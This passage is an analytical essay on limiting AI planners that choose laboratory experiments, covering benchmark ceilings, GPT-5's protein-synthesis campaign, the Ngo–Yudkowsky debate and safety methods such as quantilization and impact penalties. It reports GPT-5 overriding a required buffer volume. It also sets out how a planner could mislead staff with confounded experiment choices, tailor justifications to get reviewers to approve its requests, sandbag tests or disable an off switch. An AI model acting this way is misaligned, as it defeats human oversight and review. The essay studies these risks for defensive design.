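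This is limited evidence against feedback, because Zeng and Luo could not rule out a small benefit and tested only one batch size. Opus 5 also saw summaries of how good the predictions were, while the models in the gene tests saw the result for each gene. A biologist who learns that one member of a protein group is a hit knows which genes to try next, but a report that predictions are poor in one part of a protein gives much less guidance.

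The study also compared three models with the same options. With full control, Opus 5 scored 39.1%, Sonnet 5 scored 38.4% and Haiku 4.5 scored 37.5%, so greater capability produced only a small improvement. When the researchers withheld the list of permitted values, the software rejected at least one entry from Opus 5, the strongest model, in 509 of 648 attempts.

### How far the planners are from the ceiling

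We can estimate how much better the planners could have done in the gene tests, because the data contain all the hits. Gupta and colleagues gave each planner 640 runs, and every dataset had at least 654 hits, so a perfect planner would have found 640 hits.

For the test by Wainrib and colleagues, the total number of hits can be estimated from the results of random choice. Random choice covered 12.5% of the genes, so it should have found about 12.5% of the hits. It found 11.0 on average, which implies a total of about 88. For one feature, the paper gives the exact total, 152, and the same method gives 146.

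In the AssayBench-Loop test, 19 of the 20 screens had fewer than 1,000 hits, so a perfect planner would find all the hits in those screens. The other screen had 1,189 hits, and a perfect planner could find 84% of them. On average, a perfect planner would therefore find about 99% of a screen's hits.

| Test | Ceiling | A weaker model | A stronger model | Best planner tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
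| Gupta and colleagues | 640 hits | 6% of the ceiling (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 14% |
| Wainrib and colleagues | About 88 hits | 25% (Sonnet 4.5) | 33% (Sonnet 4.6) | 36% |
| Edwards and colleagues | 99% of hits | 14% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 25% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 28% |

The best planners therefore still have headroom of between 64% and 86% of the ceiling. More capable models got closer to the ceiling, as the weakening view predicts, but none came near it. The figures cannot be used to estimate how quickly the remaining gap would close, because each test included so few models and there is no common scale of capability.

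The gap also has a known size. If the budget is at least as large as the number of hits, a perfect planner finds them all, while random choice finds a share equal to the budget divided by the size of the menu. This gives:

highest possible enrichment factor = runs on the menu ÷ runs in the budget

With 1,000 runs on a menu of 7,975 genes, no planner could find more than about 8 times as many useful runs as random choice, however intelligent it was. The limit is about 19 times for the AssayBench-Loop screens, which measured about 19,000 genes each, and 500 ÷ 100 = 5 times in the running example. The best planners in these three tests could improve their totals by factors of at most about 7, 2.8 and 3.6.

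Even a superintelligent planner might not reach these ceilings, because they are calculated for a planner that knows every result in advance. Some recorded hits are probably chance results that a repeat of the experiment would not reproduce, and nobody could predict those from biology. The reachable ceiling is therefore lower, but AssayFormer's steady improvement with more data suggests that planners have not reached it yet.

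The share of hits a planner finds also varies with the feature it is looking for. In the test by Wainrib and colleagues, the best version of Sonnet 4.6 found 22% of the hits for one feature but about 75% for another. It did best when the hits belonged to families of related genes, so that finding one helped it find others.

### What a count of hits leaves out

The score counts a hit the same whether it leads to a new drug or tells biologists something they already knew. One of the simplest planners in the AssayBench-Loop test chose the genes that had most often been hits in earlier screens. It scored 2.87, more than Qwen3.6-27B did. But 99% of its hits were genes that cells of most types need to survive, so they revealed little about the question each screen was designed to answer. The best combined system scored 5.67, and only about 30% of its hits were genes of this kind. The two planners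 therefore probably differ much more in the useful knowledge they produce than in their scores.

The number of hits is an even weaker guide to influence. If one gene in a screen matters far more than all the others, a planner that finds 14% of the hits may find that gene while one that finds 28% misses it. The tests also end when the planner makes its last choice, before anyone has acted on the results.

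None of the gene tests involves composition. Each one starts with a stored result for a single procedure, and no run uses cells or chemicals from an earlier run. The closest is a second task by Roohani and colleagues, in which the planner chose pairs of genes to switch off together from a list of 100,576 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than twice as many hits as random choice, but every pair it could choose was already on the menu. On a menu that allows long chains of runs, the planner chooses among sequences instead of single items, so the limit of menu size divided by budget no longer applies. The twofold differences between language models in these tests could therefore greatly understate what a more capable planner would gain from such a menu.

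## Influence that passes outside the menu

In a real campaign, unlike in the gene tests, people read the results and act on them. A menu doesn't limit those actions, because it only restricts what the laboratory does.

Suppose a planner is searching for a better dye. It might ask for an ingredient that isn't on the menu, and the staff might buy it and add it. It might report that one protocol gives unreliable readings, and the staff might change the protocol or drop the project. Or it might find a good recipe, which a factory then uses to make thousands of litres without being limited by the laboratory's throughput. GPT-5's requests, reports and findings all had effects like these in its campaign with Ginkgo Bioworks.

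### What GPT-5 could choose

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 tried to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The technique mixes lysate, the machinery from broken-open cells, with DNA that encodes the protein and with salts, sugars and other reagents. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield by its brightness.

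Ginkgo's staff wrote all the laboratory protocols, and GPT-5 only filled in plans for plates of 384 small wells. This was in effect a menu of one protocol with an enormous number of settings. A standard plate tested 78 mixtures four times each. Software checked each plan against a schema, a formal description of a valid plate. The schema listed the available reagents and their permitted volumes, and fixed the layout, the controls and the number of repeats. Of the 20 microlitres in each well, the protocol used 9 for a base buffer, DNA and lysate, and GPT-5 chose what went into the other 11.

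The campaign took six months and had six rounds, numbered from 0:

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no results or example recipes |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | More reagents, internet access, a computer, fuller data, the previous record-holders' paper, new DNA and better lysate |
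| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff selected plates by scoring GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

The preprint's results section reports 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in total, although the figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. Its discussion section and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), both report more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures.

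The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and its yield of 3.04 grams per litre was 27% higher. The $698 figure came from Michael Jewett's laboratory, so it was a benchmark and not GPT-5's starting point. The cost depends on two things:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

A litre of the record-holders' mixture cost $1,676. A litre of the new one cost about $1,283 ($422 × 3.04), or 23% less. The cheaper mixture and the higher yield therefore contributed about equally to the saving.

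GPT-5 was only partly responsible for making the mixture cheaper. The protocol dispensed the same amounts of lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients, into every well. Those amounts were smaller than in Jewett's recipe, which accounts for roughly $330 of the $393 saved per litre. GPT-5's choices affected the other reagents and the yield.

The record also relied on a test outside the automated laboratory. Staff repeated the best mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where reactions probably get more oxygen. The $422 recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in a tube, but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that GPT-5 was designing.

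### Requests that changed the menu

GPT-5 wrote notebook entries to explain its designs, and in many of the round 1 entries it suggested reagents that were not on the menu. Smith and colleagues asked it to rank its suggestions, then bought those that suppliers sold and added them to the menu. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additions. Several, including glucose, potassium phosphate and catalase, became part of the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes it suggested could not be added because they were not for sale.

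Some of the requests were insightful. GPT-5 identified the ready-made building blocks of RNA as a major expense and suggested cheaper precursors. Jewett's laboratory had found that the same substitution was central to cutting reagent costs, in a paper GPT-5 had not yet seen.

Requests change which ceiling applies. The original ceiling, C(M, B), covers every planner that uses menu M with budget B. If people expand the menu to M′, the planner can exceed C(M, B), and only C(M′, B) limits it. Designers who want a ceiling for the whole campaign need to consider every menu the planner might obtain:

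ceiling with requests = max C(M′, B), taken over every menu M′ that people would approve

This ceiling depends on the staff's judgement as well as on chemistry. It can also be hard to estimate, because the number of possible mixtures grows quickly as reagents are added. A new reagent with ten permitted amounts multiplies that number by 11, since the planner can also leave it out. Twenty such reagents multiply it by 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, if the total volume allows every combination. Most of those mixtures may be useless, but staff who approve the 20 reagents one at a time cannot review them all.

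Smith and colleagues say they left out most of the enzymes because they couldn't buy them. That is a sensible filter when the goal is a cheap green protein. If a laboratory used the same filter for more dangerous work, the safety of its menu would depend on what suppliers had in stock.

One of GPT-5's designs broke the limits without a request. According to Smith and colleagues, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of base buffer to make room for more reagents. The schema did not block the error, and the wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres. Smith and colleagues say the team discovered the flaw after the run and then corrected the schema. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what seems to be the same incident differently. It says that GPT-5 entered a negative amount of water, and that technicians noticed the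 problem but ran the experiment anyway with slightly more liquid.

### A better planner and a better menu at once

The largest improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and Jewett's paper, along with more detailed results and access to the schema's code. The staff had also switched to a different DNA template and improved the lysate, and GPT-5 made more use of the reagents it had requested.

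It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each change. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett told *Nature* the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was hard to know how much his laboratory's work had helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also notes that the new DNA and lysate make the gains difficult to attribute.

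The campaign is therefore poor evidence about what a better planner can get from a fixed menu. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed at least four versions of round 3: the old materials with and without GPT-5's new tools and information, and the new materials with and without them. They would also have needed a weaker planner for comparison. The number of experiments may also explain part of the success, since GPT-5's campaign tested about 24 times as many mixtures as the 1,231 behind the earlier record.

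### Reports that changed people's decisions

In round 0, yields from repeated tests of the same mixture varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the average. GPT-5 criticised this in its notebook but had no way to change the stock solutions. The staff diluted some of them so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming. The median variation fell to 17%.

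This report was easy to check because the staff could see the variation, but conclusions about causes are harder to check. In round 5, mixtures containing spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 concluded that spermidine helps the reaction. Smith and colleagues checked the medians and found the explanation plausible, but say it needs further experiments. GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and might have added it mostly to mixtures that were better for other reasons.

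A planner could mislead people in this way even if every reading is accurate. Suppose half the mixtures contain a good buffer and yield 0.18 grams per litre, and the other half lack it and yield 0.06. The planner puts a useless additive in 90% of the buffered mixtures and 10% of the others. Mixtures with the additive then average 0.168 and those without it average 0.072, so the additive appears to more than double the yield.

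There is no sign that GPT-5 did this deliberately, and a planner could easily do it by accident. The staff could expose the mistake by adding the substance to a random half of the mixtures. But a more capable planner trying to mislead them could choose patterns that were harder to spot while using only runs on the menu. Limiting the number of bits in its reports would help only a little, because naming one of 20 ingredients takes fewer than 5 bits.

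### Findings used elsewhere

Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) now sells the AI-improved reaction mixture. Once a finding is in use outside the laboratory, the campaign's budget no longer limits its effects:

influence of a finding = effect of each use × number of uses

The campaign produced nearly 150,000 measurements, each using 20 microlitres of mixture, or about 3 litres in total. Even if every well had matched the highest average plate yield among the top recipes, 0.78 grams per litre, the campaign would have made only about 2.3 grams of protein. A manufacturer that made a kilogram for $422 a gram instead of $698 would save $276,000 without needing another run from Ginkgo's laboratory. At ten kilograms, the saving would be $2.76 million.

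The menu still affects the first part of the formula, because the planner has to make the discovery before anyone can use it. The possible gain is also limited for some goals. A perfect planner could save at most another $422 a gram, since no recipe can cost less than nothing. A finding that makes something possible for the first time, whether useful or harmful, may have no such simple limit.

Findings don't always carry over to other proteins or reaction conditions. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on 12 other proteins, only six were produced in amounts visible in a standard test. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that the model had optimized for one particular protein and would give a different answer for others (Buntz, 2026, *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*). OpenAI adds that oxygen levels and container shape can strongly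 affect yields.

A finding can also lead to another campaign. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened its automated laboratory to outside researchers, with prices starting at $39 a run. If a planner's menu rules out a follow-up experiment, the planner could describe the experiment in a report, and a reader could order it from a laboratory with different rules.

### Plans that people carry out

In 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the general question of whether a powerful planner is any safer when people carry out its plans. The debate was part of a series of online conversations about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Ngo, an AI safety researcher and the more optimistic of the two, asked about a system that writes down its plans for people to read instead of acting on them.

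Yudkowsky replied that passing a plan through people does not make it safe. He saw no obvious difference between a superintelligence that designs a tiny machine, encodes it in DNA and sends the sequence straight to a laboratory, and one that has a person type the sequence into an email. He thought the danger lay in the search for a plan that works, whoever carries it out.

Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, illustrated this with a plan for a company that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan must include responses to all kinds of obstacles, perhaps including ways to find and exploit rivals' psychological weaknesses. Such a plan would be alarming even if whatever wrote it had no goals of its own. Soares added that the argument also applies when an AI system and people keep revising a plan together. That case is closer to the Ginkgo campaign, where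 GPT-5 wrote notebook entries and the staff responded to them.

Ngo answered that solving a problem is different from trying to bring about an outcome. A system might work out the best plan for an imaginary situation without trying to get anyone to follow it. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system could be noticeably less dangerous, but thought it would still be dangerous, partly because someone could give it the real situation as input.

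Ngo then suggested that training might produce systems that spend 99% of their effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. This might be easier if the system could give only a short, general description. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be far too much if the system used it to think about killing its operators. He also argued that a short plan can be dangerous if finding it took a lot of intelligence. An instruction such as "go save the world" is short and safe but unhelpful.

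Yudkowsky also thought that a system which only analysed data it had not helped collect might be less dangerous than one that chose experiments, because choosing experiments means planning to cause particular effects. By that distinction, a planner with a menu is the more dangerous kind, since it chooses experiments. Ngo saw the difference as a matter of degree, because good science requires much less influence over the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence matters less than the abilities needed to have any.

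Much of Yudkowsky and Ngo's disagreement was about how capable a useful system has to be. Yudkowsky had in mind a system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, which he thought would require abilities well beyond human level. Ngo was more interested in systems only somewhat better than people. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he starts by observing that AI systems have solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less general ability than people had expected them to need. The Ginkgo campaign fits Ngo's view better, because finding a cheaper protein recipe did not require a plan that could overcome every obstacle. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if people use a menu to solve problems that no human expert has solved.

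### How much people can check

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that someone has to act on a result. GPT-5 could suggest an enzyme, but somebody still had to find a supplier, pay for it and load it into the machine. People can refuse at any of these stages, or try a proposal on a small scale first. Shetty and her co-founder Jason Kelly stress that people are still needed to provide the right questions and constraints, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

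How much protection human approval provides depends on whether people understand what they are approving. A biochemist who decides whether to buy glucose knows what glucose does. The person in Yudkowsky's example who retypes a DNA sequence may not know what it encodes, and so provides hardly any protection. People can also notice a problem and go ahead anyway, as the technicians who ran the overfilled plate did, if Scientific American's account is right.

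A more capable planner has more influence outside the menu only if it can find or suggest something more important, and only if people elsewhere can use the result. A more important finding is less likely on a menu for tuning one recipe than on a menu for studying how diseases spread. How soon people can use a result also depends on the field. A new drug candidate must go through clinical trials however capable the planner that found it, but a factory might adopt a cheaper mixture within weeks.

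The planner's influence also depends on people continuing to act on its advice as it improves. They probably will, because good advice leads people to trust the planner. GPT-5's early suggestions were useful, and by round 3 it had many of the reagents it had requested, as well as internet access.

Finally, people's ability to check proposals must not keep up with the planner. Suppose a planner wants a harmful ingredient and can think of 20 ways to justify the request. Reviewers have an independent 10% chance of accepting each justification, and the planner may ask only once. If it picks a justification at random, it has a 10% chance of success. If it can predict exactly how the same reviewers will respond, it succeeds whenever they would accept at least one of the 20, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

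This calculation assumes the planner is trying to get a harmful request approved. A planner without that aim might still request something harmful by mistake, but a more capable one should do so less often. Greater capability could therefore make requests safer or more dangerous depending on the planner's aim, which a list of approved protocols does nothing to determine.

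## Setting a menu's limits for a planner stronger than its authors

Menu authors who are unsure of a planner's aims and expect it to outthink them need limits that hold no matter what plan it finds. Several properties of a menu provide such limits, but all of them reduce the menu's scientific value, and some restrict a weak planner much more than a strong one.

### Properties that limit every planner

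Cutting the budget from 100 runs to 10 reduces the material in the running example to 0.2 millilitres and rules out any synthesis with more than ten steps. No planner can get around either limit, but the smaller budget hurts weak planners most. If 5 of the 500 possible runs are useful, a planner choosing ten at random finds 0.1 of them on average, one with the 95% accurate simulation finds about 1.6, and a perfect planner still finds all five.

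Coarse settings limit even the most skilled planner. Suppose a reaction works only within 5 degrees of some best temperature. If the permitted temperatures are 10 degrees apart, one of them is always close enough. If they are 30 degrees apart, the laboratory misses two-thirds of such reactions, because the planner can't pick a temperature in between.

Coarse settings restrict concentrations less reliably, because a planner that can reuse products can mix concentrations the menu doesn't offer. Equal volumes of a 0% and a 10% solution make a 5% solution, and mixing that equally with one of the originals makes 2.5% or 7.5%. Ten rounds of mixing let the planner set the concentration in steps of about 0.01 percentage points.

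*Discarding products after each run* prevents such mixing and makes a complete review practical. The running example then has only 500 runs to check, and people could carry out every one in advance and test what it makes. However, the planner can no longer carry out a synthesis of several steps unless someone has approved it as a single protocol.

*No shared state.* Runs can affect one another through more than their products, such as through a calibrated instrument or residue in a vessel. In the toy menu of Make and Calibrate, resetting the instrument before every run lowers the ceiling by almost a third, from 8.88 milligrams of product to 6. The simplest planner already achieves 6, so the best planner loses its whole advantage. The reset doesn't erase what the planner has learned, so on a larger menu a better planner could still choose better runs as the campaign went on.

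A limit of 20 microlitres a run applies equally to every planner, unless the product can grow. But small-scale results can mislead. GPT-5's cheapest recipe yielded about ten times as much protein per litre in a tube as in the small wells, so a laboratory restricted to small wells might have rejected it.

GPT-5's requests for reagents changed its menu partway through the campaign. To prevent the planner from steering the menu, designers could instead fix the list for each campaign and leave decisions about additions to people who see only standard hazard data, not the planner's arguments. A more persuasive planner would then have no better chance of approval, but good suggestions such as glucose would be delayed or lost. The planner could still influence reviewers who looked at the campaign's results, by choosing runs that made a particular ingredient seem necessary.

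### Quantilization

Designers can also restrict how the planner chooses. Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilization in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarized. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies AI safety.) In a laboratory it could work like this:

1. People choose a baseline, meaning a source of plans that they trust, such as the plans experienced chemists would write.
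2. The software draws 1,000 plans from the baseline.
3. The planner ranks them by how well it expects them to work.
4. The laboratory carries out one of the top ten, chosen at random.

Here the planner selects from the top fraction q = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

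The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline produces plan *a*, and let Q(a) be the probability that the laboratory carries it out. In 1,000 draws, the plan appears 1,000 × D(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a one in ten chance of selection. So:

Q(a) ≤ 1,000 × D(a) ÷ 10 = D(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the harm the plan would do, which is never negative. Adding up over all plans gives:

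expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × c(a) ÷ q = baseline's expected harm ÷ q

If baseline plans cause a disaster once in 100,000 campaigns, quantilizing with q = 0.01 limits the rate to once in 1,000. This limit doesn't depend on the planner's skill. Even a planner that ranked every harmful plan first could not exceed it, though the same planner could cause a disaster every time if it were free to choose any plan.

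A better planner still gets better results, because it ranks the plans more accurately. The table shows what perfect ranking would achieve, using the same two distributions as the earlier research-taste example. The lognormal column again gives a typical value.

| Fraction q | Chance of disaster, at most | Average value, normal | Typical value, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
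| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.5 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 15.3 | 144 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 16.7 | 290 |

Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% permits ten times the harm. The value rises by only 9% in the normal case but doubles in the lognormal one. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm does better.

The limit also applies to good plans. If the baseline would produce a brilliant plan once in a million draws, a planner with q = 0.01 carries it out at most once in 10,000 campaigns. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a system that simply copies a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

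### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee is only as good as the baseline, which is hard to verify. A laboratory would need about 300,000 campaigns without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that disasters happen less than once in 100,000 campaigns. At 25 days each, those campaigns would take more than 20,000 years, so designers would have to rely on an argument about the chemistry instead.

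An AI model trained to imitate trusted people may be a particularly poor baseline. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a related method that penalizes an AI system for straying from such an imitation. In an unfamiliar situation, the training data doesn't settle what the people would do, so a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions they would never take. A capable planner can wait for such a situation and then take one of those actions with little penalty. More training data barely helps, because unprecedented situations can always arise.

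If chemists would never choose a harmful plan but an imitation of them gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance, quantilizing with q = 0.01 could raise that chance to 10%. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but say that nobody yet has the tools to test the idea in practice.

Designers who have several possible baselines but don't know which are safe could use the method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). Suppose there are five baselines and at least three are safe. The method picks a baseline at random, draws a plan from it, and is more likely to accept the plan if the other baselines also give it a reasonable probability. It never accepts a plan to which three of the five give zero probability. If no plan passes within a set number of tries, the method returns nothing, so a laboratory that uses it for safety will sometimes have no plan.

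Harmful plans can also cluster at the top of the planner's ranking. If the baseline's harmful plans are spread evenly through the ranking, quantilizing leaves the risk at 1 in 100,000. The risk reaches 1 in 1,000 only if all the harmful plans are in the top 1%. That could easily happen in a search for compounds that kill bacteria, if the most effective ones also tend to be the most poisonous to people.

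Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee disappears if unnoticed benefits can offset the baseline's harm. Suppose half the baseline's plans do 100 units of unnoticed good and half do 100 units of unnoticed harm, so the average is zero. If the planner's top 1% all come from the harmful half, quantilizing does 100 units of harm. Designers therefore have to estimate the baseline's harm without subtracting any benefits.

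Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks in which the score was a flawed measure of what the designer wanted. Programs that maximized the score exploited this flaw in all three. In a pinball game, the program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers, which imitated only the higher-scoring human players, achieved the designer's real aim better than the maximizers did on every task. But they clearly beat imitation of all the players on only one task and did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

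Repeated choices are a more serious problem for a menu. Suppose a disaster requires two particular runs, which the baseline picks independently and combines once in 100,000 campaigns. If the planner quantilizes each run separately with q = 0.01, it can make each of the two 100 times as likely. The pair becomes up to 10,000 times as likely, and the risk rises to 10%. To keep the overall factor at 100 for a campaign of 100 runs, each run would need:

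q = 0.01^(1/100) ≈ 0.955

The planner could then reject only the worst 4.5% of its options at each step, which leaves it little scope to plan.

Designers can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans that specify how to respond to every result. Even so, a laboratory that ran 100 campaigns, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, would have up to about a 10% chance of at least one. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to long series of choices and shows how to calculate the best policy efficiently. But it assumes that the hidden harms of different choices are independent, which is false if one run makes an ingredient that is dangerous only when combined with another.

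### Measuring what becomes possible

Other methods don't need a trusted source of plans. They compare what is possible after an AI system acts with what would have been possible if it had done nothing, and lower the system's reward to penalize the difference.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want an agent to walk around a vase instead of breaking it, but still to break eggs when asked for an omelette. With a suitable penalty, the agent makes irreversible changes only when the task is worth it. Let R(x; z) measure, from 0 to 1, how easily the best possible policy can get from state *x* to state *z*. Then:

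relative reachability penalty = average over all states z of max{R(baseline; z) − R(current; z), 0}

Here the baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Suppose a laboratory has eight possible states, all reachable. If a run uses up the last of a reagent and makes two of those states permanently unreachable, the penalty is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 (counting only whether a state is reachable, not how quickly).

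Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with a set of extra goals. The attainable utility of a goal is how well an agent could achieve it from now on. The score for an action is:

reward − λ × (total change in attainable utilities ÷ total attainable utility after doing nothing)

Suppose the extra goals are to make red, blue and green dye, and the planner could make 10 units of any one of them if it now did nothing. A proposed run would change these amounts to 10, 6 and 12. The total change is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, and dividing by the original total of 30 gives 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the run's reward falls by 0.1.

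The 2-unit gain in green dye counts against the run just as the loss of blue does. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to pursue nearly every goal. Their full method behaved well in all five of the small grid worlds they tested, while a version that penalized only losses disabled the switch. Gains may be the greater worry for a menu too, since a planner that stockpiles an ingredient can make more later. The extra goals were random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect, but a real laboratory is far more complicated than these grids.

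Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the size of an impact is a poor measure of its harm. If a chemical plant's AI system is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. The penalty's strength, λ, is also hard to set, because designers who start with a high value and reduce it step by step may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

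These methods can also miss harm that comes from a chain of actions. To catch delayed effects, they often simulate an action followed by a period of doing nothing. An unstable ingredient that must be used at once would decompose during that period, so the run that made it would look harmless. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that researchers still struggle even to define low impact.

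### Possible for which planner?

Both methods depend on what is "possible", which could mean possible for the present planner or for an ideal one. In the example of doubling and adding one, suppose the menu's authors want to know whether any planner can reach 1,000 in 100 runs. If they test a planner that only adds, it reaches only 101, and they may conclude that the menu is safe even though an ideal planner reaches 1,000 in 14 runs.

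Krakovna and colleagues define reachability by the best possible policy, and Turner and colleagues define attainable utility by the best achievable value, so both formal definitions use an ideal planner. In their experiments, however, Turner and colleagues used values the agent had learned through practice, which are only estimates of the best achievable values.

If a menu's authors show that even an ideal planner could not make a product, they don't have to re-examine that conclusion when they install a better model. They would have to re-examine it if the menu, the stock or the budget changed, or if somebody discovered a relevant reaction they had not considered. But it is often too hard to calculate what an ideal planner could make, and a cautious estimate may rule out many harmless menus.

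If "possible" means possible for the present planner, testing is much easier, but the results no longer apply once the model is replaced. For example, Lindner and colleagues note that a system with better predictions predicts more of the small changes that any action causes, so a penalty that suited its predecessor may stop it from doing anything. They advise against solving this by making predictions worse, since a system needs good predictions to avoid side effects.

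A sensible compromise is to prove limits for an ideal planner where the proof is easy, as it is for volumes of material, and to retest everything else with each new model. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), another version of Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, proposes judging an AI system's choice from a list of research projects by funding both that project and a random one from the list, then rewarding the system for the difference. A laboratory could likewise choose some experiments at random from its menu. If a new model beats random choice by far more than the old one did, the old tests no longer show what the planner can do. A small difference would be weaker evidence, because a planner that recognized the test could hold back.

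Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the restriction continuously instead. Weaker AI models or other overseers score each proposed action and a cautious default. The penalty is the total difference between the scores, so nobody has to calculate what an ideal planner could do. After each action, the strength of the penalty changes:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

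Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 1, a target of 1% bad outcomes, and a loss of 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.99 and each good one lowers it by 0.01, so it takes 99 good outcomes to offset one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays at or below the target if a strong enough penalty makes the system safe. In their tests, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the target rate.

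This method could adapt to a new planner without a fresh review of the menu. But it learns from failures, and somebody must notice each one, so it is better suited to problems like spoiled samples than to a single catastrophe. If every overseer gives a harmful run the same score as the default, the penalty is zero however large λ becomes.

### The trade-off with discovery

Limiting how hard a planner optimizes can make it less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, expects that making AI systems optimize less would significantly reduce their performance, and doubts that the safety benefit would be worth the loss. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilization is most useful when some fairly common plans do much better than average. Scientific discovery, however, often depends on rare plans.

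Several features that help scientists also reward a better planner. High contrast makes finding the best run more important. Chaining allows new products but also gives the planner sequences to choose from. More runs help a random planner catch up on a menu of separate tests, but they can widen the gap on a menu with chains. For example, starting from 1, a planner that only adds one reaches 8 after seven runs, while a planner that doubles reaches 128, which is 16 times as much. After 14 runs, they reach 15 and 16,384, a ratio of about 1,100.

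Some additions, such as pooled tests, make a menu more useful without giving a stronger planner much of an advantage. The same is true of a synthesis approved as a single protocol, provided that the planner cannot access its intermediate products. Authors who want more science from a menu can start with additions like these and allow free chaining only where the worst product the planner could make is tolerable. A laboratory that mixes dyes may meet that condition, but one that grows pathogens would have to give up many possible discoveries to get the same assurance.
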